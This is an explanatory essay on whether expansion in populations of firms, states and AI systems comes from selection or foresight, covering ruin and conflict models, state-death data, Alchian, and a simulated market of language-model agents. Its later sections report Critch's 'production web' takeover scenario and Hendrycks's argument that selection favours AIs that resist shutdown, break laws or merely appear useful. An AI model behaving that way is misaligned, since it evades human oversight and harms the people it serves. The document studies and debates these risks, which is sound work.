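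A system that survives in this example usually grows, because it keeps its gains. A holder might instead discard everything above a fixed ceiling. It will then be ruined eventually, since a long enough run of bad luck is certain to come, but it can postpone this for a very long time:

| Reserve or ceiling | Chance of ruin if the system keeps all gains | Average rounds until ruin if it discards gains above the ceiling |
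|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 45 |
| 10 | 13% | 250 |
| 20 | 2% | 2,800 |
| 40 | 0.03% | 168,000 |

At higher ceilings, every three or four extra units roughly double the holder's expected lifetime. A modest store is enough for any practical purpose, and the holder never has to take from others.

Sorting by survival would favour larger reserves here, but only to a limited extent. If a thousand systems start with 5 units each, another thousand start with 20, and all keep their gains, about 633 of the first group and 982 of the second survive in the long run. The share of better-stocked systems rises from half to about 61 percent and then stops changing.

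The calculation assumes that losses are small and independent of each other. A fire that burns down a warehouse destroys a large store as easily as a small one, so dividing the store between two places protects the owner better than doubling it. And if losses are at least as likely as gains, a system that operates indefinitely will eventually be ruined, however large its reserve.

### Strength against a rival

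Weather doesn't get worse because someone has built a bigger barn, but a rival can grow. Economists describe fights, lawsuits and election campaigns with contest success functions, which turn the resources on each side into chances of winning. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, review the common ones. In the simplest, a side's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the total. If a defender has strength *D* and an attacker has strength *A*, the defender wins with probability

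$$\frac{D}{D+A}.$$

A defender with 10 units has a 50 percent chance against an attacker with 10, but only a 20 percent chance against an attacker with 40. To win nine times in ten, the defender needs 90 units against the smaller attacker and 360 against the larger one. No fixed reserve is enough, because the attacker can always grow further. If both sides double their strength, both have expanded but their odds stay the same.

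Strength matters more in some contests than in others. A more general version of the formula raises *D* and *A* to a power μ, which measures how reliably the stronger side wins. The defender with 10 units has a 6 percent chance of beating 40 when μ is 2, and a 33 percent chance when μ is one half. As μ approaches zero, each side's chance approaches 50 percent regardless of strength, so there is no point in growing to win.

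Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that success may depend on the difference between the two sides' strengths instead of the ratio. If so, a side with a strength of 10 facing a rival with 40 would have the same chance of winning after both gained 100, whereas under the ratio rule its chance would rise from 20 to 44 percent. According to Hwang, the choice of rule can drastically change a model's results, and there is no consensus about which rule is more plausible. But a fixed reserve fails under both, because a rival can keep increasing both its lead and its share of the total.

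The evidence from real battles is thin. Jia and Skaperdas describe a database of battles fought between 1600 and 1989, in which military historians scored each army on qualities such as morale and leadership. Using this database, Rotte and Schmidt found that greater numbers helped attackers win throughout the period. But better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, while an increase of one in the ratio of forces raised it by about 5. The historians knew who had won when they assigned the scores, so they may have overrated the winners' leadership. Still, size is clearly not the only thing that makes a state hard to defeat.

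Contests can produce expansion without reproduction or foresight if the winner absorbs the loser. Suppose 64 systems with 10 units each fight in pairs, and each winner takes everything the loser had and goes on to the next round. After six rounds, one system holds all 640 units. It may have won only by luck, since both sides held the same number of units in every contest.

Now suppose one of the 64 is a holder that never takes anything from those it defeats. It meets a rival with 10 units in the first round, 20 in the second, and 320 in the sixth. Its chance of surviving all six rounds is

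$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac15\times\tfrac19\times\tfrac1{17}\times\tfrac1{33},$$

or about 1 in 150,000. A system that absorbs its defeated rivals has a chance of 1 in 64. Sorting by survival therefore strongly favours growers in this tournament, even though no system has offspring and the total never increases.

### When the defender has an advantage

The tournament treats attackers and defenders alike, but a defender often has walls, difficult ground or better knowledge of the area. Jia and Skaperdas note that the defender typically, though not always, has the advantage. One can include this by multiplying the defender's strength by a constant *a*, so that it wins with probability

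$$\frac{aD}{aD+A}.$$

A defender with 10 units facing an attacker with 40 has an even chance of winning if *a* is 4, and wins nine times in ten if *a* is 36. In the tournament, a multiplier of 9 raises the holder's chance of surviving all six rounds from 1 in 150,000 to about 1 in 47, with rivals growing as before.

A large enough multiplier can also stop an arms race. Suppose two systems each keep 10 units for random losses. Each also wants enough for a 90 percent chance of repelling an attack with everything the other has. This takes 9/*a* units of defence for every unit the rival holds, so a system facing a rival with *y* units wants

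$$10 + \frac{9}{a}\,y$$

units in total.

If the defender has no advantage, *a* is 1. If both start with 10 units, each then wants 100, then 910, then 8,200, and they keep growing until they run out of resources. With *a* at 18, each wants 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and both settle at 20. So there is again a size that is enough, though it is twice what the weather alone would require.

The race settles whenever the multiplier *a* is greater than 9, the ratio of wins to losses that each side requires. If each side requires a 99 percent chance of winning, *a* must exceed 99. Alliances also raise the threshold, because a system that expects four equal rivals to attack together needs a multiplier four times as large.

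A defensive multiplier lets each side hold its position without having to outgrow the other. But however large the multiplier is, it protects a holder only while potential attackers stay below some size.

Robert Jervis applied this idea to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When a state arms to protect itself, it often makes its neighbours less safe, and they arm in turn. Jervis argued that this problem is much less severe if defending is easier than attacking, especially if neighbours can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Fortifications, for example, protect a border without threatening anyone across it.

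### Two accounts of why states seek power

States are the main historical case of systems that grow and die without regularly reproducing. They sometimes split or found colonies that become independent, but a state that survives for five hundred years usually produces no others. Realist political scientists, who explain the behaviour of states mainly by the lack of any authority above them, disagree about how much power a state should seek.

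Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states seek at least their own survival and that power is a means to it. A state without a protector has to look after itself. Waltz compared states to firms in a market, which fall behind or disappear if they don't match their competitors. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, for instance, other countries copied the Prussian general staff.

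Waltz's argument relies mainly on elimination and on states imitating successful ones. Rulers don't need to plan well, because those who do badly suffer for it under competition and the rest can see what worked. The argument also doesn't imply that states should grow as large as they can. Waltz expected weaker states to combine against a very strong one, so gaining power can make a state less safe.

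Under the ratio rule, for example, a state with 20 units has an even chance against a neighbour with 20. If it grows to 40 and this drives three neighbours with 20 each into an alliance, it faces 60 units and its chance falls to 40 percent, so doubling in size has made it easier to defeat.

John Mearsheimer drew a different conclusion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumed that great powers have no authority above them, can hurt each other, can't be sure of each other's intentions, want to survive, and act rationally. He argued that each should therefore seek as much power relative to the others as it can get. The safest state is a hegemon, one so strong that no other can seriously challenge it.

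This argument relies on anticipation. A great power can see that a neighbour may be stronger or less friendly in twenty years without having lost a war or watched another state lose one. Mearsheimer stressed how hard it is to know how much power will be enough. The states he describes are like the defender without a multiplier, because how much they need depends on what rivals will have later.

Mearsheimer thought that a rational state holds off when an attack would probably fail or would strengthen its rivals. He also thought that large bodies of water make it nearly impossible for a state to dominate the whole world, so great powers aim to dominate their own region and to prevent any other state from dominating another.

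Much of the disagreement is about how easy conquest is. Mearsheimer cited a count in which the side that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, or about 62 percent. This suggests that attacking can be worthwhile, but it doesn't measure the defender's advantage. States choose which wars to start, and if they mostly attack when they expect to win, attackers will have a good record even if defending is much easier than attacking when the two sides are equally strong.

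### State death since 1816

Waltz himself observed that states die far less often than firms do. If elimination is rare, it can only change the population slowly. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. She found that 66 of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 died, 50 of them violently.

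Most of the violent state deaths came before the end of the Second World War. Fazal has put the rate before then at about one state every three years. If there were around sixty states at a time, each had a yearly risk of a little over half a percent, and eliminating half of them would have taken more than a century. That is a serious danger over a state's lifetime, but a government can enlarge its army within a few years, so much of the change in how states behave probably happened without any state dying.

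Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die. Each rival might leave the buffer alone if it could trust the other to do the same. Since it can't, it has a reason to take the buffer first. This resembles the case of the builders who carry planks indoors because another team is coming, except that the buffer's territory already belongs to somebody.

The finding complicates the argument from elimination. If a state's location largely determines whether it dies, conquest may remove states that were no more modest and no less efficient than the survivors. The survivors can still grow by absorbing them, as in the tournament. But competition selects for expansive behaviour only if that behaviour helps states survive or grow, and a count of state deaths can't establish that.

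Elimination and anticipation are also hard to separate in the data. When one state annexes another, the number of states falls and the survivor's territory grows, whether its ruler wanted the land for its own sake or feared that a rival would get it. Anticipation probably caused many of the eliminations of buffer states.

After 1945, violent state death became rare. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition reversed the annexation within seven months. The end of the colonial empires also produced dozens of new states. The United Nations started with 51 members and now has 193, many of them small and weakly defended. We would not expect this if competition always favoured larger states.

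Fazal attributes this to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported and sometimes enforced. States still invade each other, but they more often replace a government than abolish a country. The norm works somewhat like the Bourgeois rule among animals, since it protects whoever already holds a territory. But under the norm, outsiders may punish an intruder, so a small state doesn't have to be dangerous by itself.

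Around the same time, nuclear weapons also made it much more dangerous to attack the states that had them or their close allies, and trade let countries get resources without conquering land. It is hard to tell how much each contributed to the decline of conquest, though nuclear weapons can't directly explain why the many small states with neither weapons nor a nuclear ally have survived. Whatever the cause, states kept competing while conquest declined, so rivalry alone doesn't determine how much territory they take.

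### Warfare and the growth of large states

Fazal's data cover less than two centuries, but large states are far older. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues simulated how such states might have spread across Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They divided the land into squares about 100 kilometres wide. Each farming square began as an independent community that could attack and annex its neighbours.

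Communities in the simulation can have "ultrasocial" traits, institutions that help large groups cooperate, such as a bureaucracy or a shared religion. These traits take resources to maintain, so communities tend to lose them without war. They make a state stronger in war and less likely to fall apart as it grows. When a state conquers a square, it sometimes replaces the local institutions with its own.

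The intensity of war depended on geography and military technology. Mountains made a square easier to defend, as a larger multiplier would. Horse-based technologies, such as chariots and cavalry, spread outward from the Eurasian steppe and made war more destructive. Losers there were then more likely to have their institutions replaced, and selection for ultrasocial traits grew stronger.

Turchin and colleagues compared the simulation's results with historical maps of large states. The simulation accounted for 65 percent of the variation in where and when such states existed, but only 16 percent when they removed the spread of military technology. This is fairly strong evidence that large states appeared where war was most intense, and that terrain and horses strongly influenced where that was.

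The simulation also suggests an answer to the objection that sorting by survival can't build anything complex. Its states don't have offspring, but they spread their institutions to the territory they conquer. A useful institution can therefore become more common and combine with others, even if the state that carried it later breaks up. Purely static sorting, as with the snowflakes, would not allow this.

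In the simulation, selection produces the pattern without any ruler predicting an attack or enlarging an army in advance, which supports the view that foresight isn't necessary. But the fit to the maps doesn't establish that real states grew this way. If rulers near the steppe saw the danger and built larger states before they were conquered, large states would have appeared in much the same places at much the same times. To tell which happened, historians would need to know whether institutions spread mainly because conquerors imposed them or because threatened neighbours adopted them first, and maps of territory don't show this.

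## Whether the population or its members explain the expansion

It is uncertain how large states arose near the steppe, and the same uncertainty comes up wherever expanding systems become common. Either different systems now make up the population, or the same systems have changed.

Imagine a street with ten bakeries. Five have one oven and five have three, so the average is two. Ten years later, every bakery has three. The small bakeries may have closed and the large ones opened branches in the empty shops, or each small bakery may have bought two more ovens. Counting the ovens wouldn't show which had happened.

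George Price, who worked on the Hawk-Dove game with Maynard Smith, also devised a formula that separates the two kinds of change. Let *z* be a bakery's number of ovens. Let *w* be the number of bakeries it has turned into ten years later, so that *w* is 0 if it closed and 2 if it opened a branch. If the total number of bakeries stays the same, the average number of ovens changes by

$$\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

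The covariance measures the extent to which bakeries with more ovens tended to survive and open branches. The other term is the average number of ovens that bakeries added to those they already had. Suppose two small bakeries closed, two large ones opened branches in their place, and the other three small ones bought two ovens each. The first term is then 0.4 and the second is 0.6, which add up to the increase of one oven.

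The formula divides up the change but doesn't identify its causes. The three owners may have bought ovens because they saw two neighbours go out of business. In that case, the formula would still attribute the whole 0.6 to changes within bakeries, although none of it would have happened without the closures. Finding the cause requires asking what the street would look like if no bakery had closed, or if the owners hadn't noticed the closures.

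### What selection explains about an individual

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that selection explains the make-up of a population but not the traits of the individuals in it. His example is a classroom that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular child does, which depends on how that child learned to read. Under a different rule, the same child would read equally well but might not be in the room.

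If Sober is right, the closures explain why the street has only large bakeries, but they can't explain why any one bakery is large.

Karen Neander replied that evolution differs from the classroom because selection is cumulative. The children learned to read before anyone applied the rule, whereas in evolution the survivors of one round of selection produce the variants for the next. Suppose a useful trait needs two mutations, each occurring in one birth in a million, in a species with a million births per generation. If only one animal in each generation carries the first mutation and it has a single offspring, the chance that the second mutation joins the first is one in a million per generation. Once selection has spread the first mutation to every animal, the two occur together about once per generation. Selection therefore helps to explain why the trait arose, much as keeping the correct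 letters helps to open Arthur's lock.

A narrower form of Sober's position survives this, and Helgeson (2015) states it carefully in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*. The question is whether selection explains why an organism has a trait rather than *that same organism* lacking it. Suppose selection favours one parent over another, and the favoured parent has an offspring that inherits its trait. If selection had favoured the other parent, a different offspring would have been born with a different trait. So selection may explain why the first offspring exists instead of the second, but not why the first has its trait, because that offspring would never have existed under different selection.

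This reasoning assumes that an organism could not have had different parents. Critics have treated the assumption as a weakness of Sober's view, but Helgeson argues that they also need a rule about identity, to explain why the organism at the end of a different evolutionary history would still be the same one. Everyday judgements don't help much. Someone who took the subway to work would obviously be the same person if they had walked, because the two stories share a past up to the choice of transport. Organisms produced by different histories of selection have no such shared past, since the histories diverged before either organism was born.

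Limited resources don't clearly settle the question either. Bence Nanay argued that the case for Sober's view ignores their importance, and that cumulative selection can help explain an individual's adaptations after all. *What Selection Can and Cannot Explain* (2013) replies that Nanay's criticism does not address Sober's actual position.

The identity problem mostly disappears for firms and states, because they often live through the competition that shapes them. A bakery that has been on the street for ten years could have stayed small and still been the same bakery. Likewise, in the earlier tournament among 64 systems, the winner holds 640 units because it won six contests and absorbed the losers. If it had lost any contest, the same system would have disappeared.

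The contests that eliminate other systems therefore also explain how much the winner holds, but not why it absorbs those it defeats, because it was disposed to do so before the first contest. To explain that disposition, one would have to look at how the system came about or whether it learned from what happened to others.

### Firms that adapt and firms that the market adopts

Economists face a similar choice when they explain why firms behave as they do. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected to the usual assumption that firms choose whatever will maximize their profits. When the future is uncertain, each choice could lead to a range of profits, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can reliably pick the best one. Firms that make profits nevertheless survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

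Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the people on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic appears there instead, even though no traveller has changed course. In such cases "the environment has adopted them", although the travellers may seem to have adapted to the environment.

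The same thing can happen when wages rise. Suppose every employer truthfully reports that higher wages haven't changed how the firm uses labour. Firms that already relied less on labour now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour. Interviewing employers would not reveal this. Similarly, even complete records of what rulers thought would not show how much of a region's expansion came from the elimination of modest states.

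Surviving a long time isn't good evidence of foresight either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, around ten would remain after a thousand years. Someone who saw only those pairs might look for a reason they lasted, even though it was chance.

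In this account, survival requires profit but not growth. A bakery that earns slightly more than it spends can stay in business with one oven for a century. The market will favour growing bakeries only if staying the same size makes losses more likely, for example because large bakeries can sell bread for less than it costs a small one to bake.

Alchian didn't deny that firms plan. After presenting the model without foresight, he added imitation and trial and error. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and they sometimes innovate by copying badly. He regarded imitation, innovation and profit as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

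Imitation is hard to classify as either a change of membership or a change in the members. When a small bakery copies a large one, a type spreads through the population, but the bakery has also changed its own behaviour. Copying requires only knowledge of what has worked, whereas the builders who carried planks indoors acted on what they expected to happen. Waltz's states copy winners, as Alchian's firms do, while Mearsheimer's states act on expectations, as the builders did.

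According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire Alchian's paper for reviving their approach, and mainstream economists value it as a defence of the idea that firms maximize. Both schools can cite it because Alchian held that foresight is sufficient for the outcome but not necessary. If either foresight or elimination could have produced what we observe, we can't tell from the outcome alone which one did.

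### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) attributes the expansion to the population, specifically to the pressures its members exert on each other. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. For example, if one person wanders off while a group is walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even though different people may lead at different times.

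The group fits the definition of a steering system, although Critch prefers not to call such processes agents. He suggests that competitive pressure can similarly act as a control loop that keeps an economy on course toward faster production. In this view, the firms are its replaceable parts.

Critch's main illustration is a story about a "production web". Software companies sell an AI tool that helps managers and soon does most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with each other in materials, construction and utilities, until they can operate without anything from outside the web. Machines replace nearly all their workers. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies harm consumers. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible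 with human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them. Land, water and oxygen eventually run short, and humans die out.

Critch then changes who does what. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and governments demand better reports, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. Both end the same way as the original story. In a faster version, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. They divide the planet into sectors to avoid conflict, and each fortifies its own sector in case the others attack later. Fortifying depends on foresight, so even this story doesn't rely on selection alone.

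The stories illustrate the idea clearly but are weak evidence for it, because their author chose how they end. Every version assumes that companies that automate less fall behind, and that enough companies take the most efficient option available. One commenter thought these assumptions left out how long large firms can stay inefficient and how customers might react.

Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the comments, that the failures look like ordinary cases of AI systems not doing what their owners want. Christiano pointed out that a firm run by an AI that served its shareholders would also automate, join the trading network and produce efficiently. It could compete just as well and then spend the proceeds on its owners, as his strategy-stealing assumption implies. Competition explains why firms produce and save so much, but not why nobody gets to enjoy the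 result.

Critch answered that the owners would give up control step by step. A board slows its company down by regularly checking the automated chief executive's decisions, so it asks for fewer checks. Every board would prefer that all boards kept checking, but they fail to agree to do so. Christiano replied that an AI that satisfies its owners with each decision while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of a misaligned system.

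They also disagreed about how fast selection would work. Christiano considered an owner who saves 95 percent of income in a world where the average is 99 percent. He estimated that the owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss is even smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved. The owner's wealth then grows by 10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900-fold, which leaves roughly 69 percent of the original share. If the two kinds of firm differ only in how much they save, selection can't drive humans out of the economy within a few years. Critch expected firms that care only about production to have a larger early advantage, because they might cooperate better with each other than firms with complicated values. Christiano doubted this, since a firm that shared its methods freely with competitors would fall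 behind.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about firms whose AI reliably serves them. A small difference in saving isn't enough to explain why firms that look after their owners would grow more slowly, so the story needs another reason. But this doesn't refute the idea that the process is insensitive to particular firms. Critch regards explanations based on agents and those based on competitive pressure as complementary, and thinks people should try both to give AI systems better preferences and to reduce the pressure.

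### Replacing members and removing causes

Critch's changes to the agents in his scenarios suggest a test in which one member is replaced to see whether expansion still follows. If it does, that member wasn't necessary, but the result doesn't show whether selection or foresight was at work. Expansion would still follow among Mearsheimer's great powers because any replacement would reason in the same way, and in a population of toads because other fast toads would reach the front.

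A population can also fail the test when selection explains all of the expansion. In the example of ninety-nine holders and one grower, nothing expands if another holder replaces the grower, so the test measures whether the population has another grower.

It becomes more useful alongside three others, each of which removes a possible cause:

- Remove foresight, so that no system can predict its rivals or learn the rules of the competition.
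- Remove differences in success, by choosing at random which systems survive and make copies.
- Remove heredity, so that a new system's behaviour doesn't depend on its parent's.

Two of the earlier examples give nearly opposite results. In one, a mindless grower that spreads by copying itself shares the environment with ninety-nine holders. In the other, all hundred systems foresee that the pool will run out, so they reinvest.

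| Change | One mindless grower | A hundred planners |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one member with a holder | No expansion, if it was the grower | The pool runs out at almost the same time |
| Remove foresight | No effect | They go back to holding |
| Remove differences in success | Growers stay at 1% on average | All still reinvest |
| Remove heredity | About 7 new units in 344 cycles, instead of 900 | New systems work out the plan for themselves |

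The figure of 7 is based on the assumption that each new copy has a 1 percent chance of being a grower, whatever its parent was. The original grower keeps making copies, but nearly all of them are holders, which make no copies.

Real cases are harder to interpret when both causes are present. If either cause is enough alone, expansion continues when the other is removed, and an observer might wrongly conclude that neither matters. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to remove both causes together as well as separately. Nobody can do this to bakeries or states, but researchers can do some of it with software agents.

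### Language models in two markets

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition among language-model agents that couldn't strategize. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In every round, all 20 were given the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

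Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for submitting any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged them one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote and didn't penalise mistakes. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation.

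Pilgrim and colleagues designed their experiment to rule out foresight. Nobody told the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. The agents had no memory and got no feedback on their answers. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't told the rules either.

They also ran a neutral version without payments or bankruptcies. In each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents. This kept variation and heredity but removed differences in success. They ran each of the three conditions ten times, with these average results:

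| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

These directions make sense given the payments. In the market with fines, an agent breaks even if it is right 80 percent of the time. The first agents lost about 215 units per round on average, and the last ones gained about 70. In the market with charges, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. One that writes 309 goes bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that writes 160 lasts until its seventeenth. The average agent in this market was still losing money at the end, but more slowly. An agent only had to do better than the others in its market.

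Even in the neutral runs, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, about half as much as in the market with fines. This rise wasn't statistically significant, but with only ten runs it could easily be real. Rewriting may tend to produce longer prompts that encourage more careful work. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared the final populations and found significantly higher accuracy in the market with fines than in the neutral runs. Token use was also higher in the market, but not significantly, so they don't attribute the change in token use to selection.

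The comparison may understate how much selection improved accuracy. The neutral runs replaced two agents per round, while the market with fines replaced only 0.74 on average, so any bias in the rewriting had more chances to build up in the neutral runs. The market with charges gives clearer evidence, because both accuracy and token use moved against the neutral trend.

Family trees support the same conclusion. On average, 6.7 of the 20 founders had descendants at the end of the neutral runs, compared with 5.1 in the market with fines and 1.3 in the market with charges. In eight of the ten runs with charges, every remaining agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

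Selection can therefore change how a population behaves without any member trying to change, as Alchian argued with his travellers. It can also change traits that it does not directly favour. In the market with charges, payments did not depend on accuracy, yet accuracy collapsed because agents that write out fewer steps make more mistakes. Answer length and accuracy were strongly correlated (about 0.8) in all three conditions, so the link comes from the language model and not from the market. The collapse is explained by the population and its members together, because the payments favoured short answers and the agents made more errors when they gave them.

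The successful prompts also show what was passed on. Under fines, late prompts told agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations. Under charges, they contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". It would be odd to ask why a particular agent had that prompt instead of another, since only its prompt distinguished it from the other agents. Sober's distinction fits this case unusually well, because the market explains why prompts like this became common, while the model that rewrote the parent's prompt produced the wording of each one.

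The experiment also counts against the idea that competition always favours systems that use more resources. Charging for tokens cut their use by almost half, with the same model, tasks and method of replacing agents. A frugal lineage still grew in number, as the plankton with the lowest *R\** did, but each member of the lineage used fewer tokens than its ancestors had.

The neutral runs removed differences in survival and copying at the same time, so they can't separate the effect of bankruptcy from the effect of copying the most profitable agents. No run removed heredity by giving each new agent a fresh variation on the original prompt. If accuracy still reached 94 percent in such a run, sorting among unrelated newcomers would be enough to produce it, without improvements accumulating along a lineage.

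The rules also left little room for expansion. The number of agents stayed at 20, and money protected an agent from bankruptcy but couldn't buy more computing power or pay for copies. A market in which agents could reinvest their profits would test more directly whether growers displace holders, and telling some agents the rules would show how much foresight adds.

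## Whether AI systems form a population under natural selection

The language-model agents in the two simulated markets evolved because researchers set up the markets that way. Outside such experiments, AI systems also exist in many versions, and some spread much further than others. It is less clear whether this makes them a population under natural selection, and whether such a population would come to consist mostly of systems that acquire and defend more than people want them to.

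### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument for both claims is Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). It starts with competition among companies and among armed forces. An AI that works faster and more cheaply than a person gives its owner an advantage, so rivals have to use one too. At first people check its work carefully, but checking takes time, and they stop after months without having to correct anything. They start giving it vague tasks, such as running a marketing campaign, along with access to bank accounts and the authority to hire people. Hendrycks expects companies and countries that resist this to lose out to those that don't.

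AI systems then meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary, because companies, armies and private users want them for different tasks. Later versions resemble earlier ones, because developers modify existing systems, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Some versions spread more than others, because more people buy, copy or imitate them. Hendrycks points out that none of this requires a system to copy itself. Web browsers don't copy themselves, but users left Internet Explorer for rivals such as Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome.

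The next step concerns which traits spread. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. If two AIs do the same job equally well, but one is easy to switch off and a company's daily operations depend on the other, the company is more likely to keep the second. An AI that will break the law when it can get away with it has more options than one that never will, so it should sometimes do better. An AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Money and influence help with most tasks, so systems that seek them should spread too.

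These claims concern differential success, which the general argument about holders and growers left out. They are plausible but not certain. For example, an AI that breaks the law may have more options, but it can also cost its owner money through fines and lost customers.

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that the argument lacked a model. This matters because Lewontin's conditions imply that the mix of types will change but don't determine how fast. Suppose one AI in a million has a selfish trait that gives it a 1 percent advantage per generation. By the replicator equation, AIs with the trait will make up half the population after about 1,400 generations. That is more than a century if a generation lasts a month, but about a day if it lasts a minute. Hendrycks expects generations to become very short once AIs develop other AIs. While people still decide on each release, a generation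 lasts weeks or months, so the speed of selection depends heavily on whether people or AIs do the copying.

### Routes to altruism

Selection has also produced ants that work for their queen and vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours. Hendrycks considers the main explanations of such behaviour and doubts that the same mechanisms would lead AIs to help people.

Animals can gain by helping others that will help them later, or by earning a reputation for being helpful. This works only while both sides have something to offer. People readily cooperate with one another but seldom with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks AIs far more capable than us would have just as little reason to cooperate with us.

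Animals also help relatives, which carry many of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton, who co-wrote the model of seed dispersal, showed that a tendency to help relatives can spread if

$$rb > c,$$

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *c* is what the helper gives up. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the loss. Between humans and AIs, *r* is practically zero, so no realistic benefit is large enough. Two copies of the same AI have a relatedness of one, so selection could make them very helpful to each other.

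Groups that cooperate can outdo groups that don't, but a group of AIs would gain from including humans only if the humans contributed something. Very intelligent AIs might also work out what is morally right, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect humans only if moral claims can be true, the true ones are good for humans, and AIs choose to follow them. An AI trying to maximise pleasure might conclude that machines could make better use of the space and energy people take up.

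Much of this agrees with Millidge, who expected cooperation to develop only among agents of roughly equal power. But it doesn't mention that most dogs are gentle with people mainly because people chose which dogs to breed. Hendrycks discusses human choices mainly as a way to counteract selection, while the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich treat them as part of selection.

### From clear cases to marginal ones

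In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but think this settles very little. They use a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which places populations on several scales. In the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, individuals vary a lot and make accurate but imperfect copies of themselves. Their success depends more on their own features than on luck, and a small change in design usually affects it only slightly. Such a population can build up complex adaptations without anyone guiding it.

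Many populations fall short of this on one scale or another. Slime moulds have no clear division between generations. Empires grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction. Most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so a better virus appears only when somebody writes one.

Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems to fall some way short of the clearest cases of a population under natural selection. Engineers can often predict what a change will do, so they make large jumps or start again with a new design, whereas living things mostly change in small steps. Companies also borrow each other's ideas, and some publish their models for anyone to use, so a company's new model can succeed with traits that none of its earlier models had. Above all, people decide which systems to develop, release and discontinue.

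Design and borrowing alone don't make a harmful trait less likely to spread. Bacteria often acquire antibiotic resistance from other lineages, and the learners in Lo and Zhao's model adapted much faster when they could search for improvements. AI may be a poor example of Darwinian evolution and still change very quickly. Any reassurance must come from people doing the choosing, which Boudry and Friederich also consider the most important difference.

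### Breeding and going feral

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders have often favoured meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. Such breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions and produces the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. They say AI meets the conditions in a broad sense that includes breeding, but his conclusion about selfish traits relies on evidence from blind selection, which nobody guides.

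Boudry and Friederich think people's liking for floppy ears is enough to explain the breeding of cocker spaniels. They find it misleading, though possible, to describe this breeding in terms of selfishness and say that the spaniels' genes manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears. Their objection seems right. An AI that spreads because it serves its users well shouldn't count as evidence that selection favours AIs that work against their users.

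A domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, though, because the outcome of breeding depends on what the breeders want. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill while fully controlling which ones it copied.

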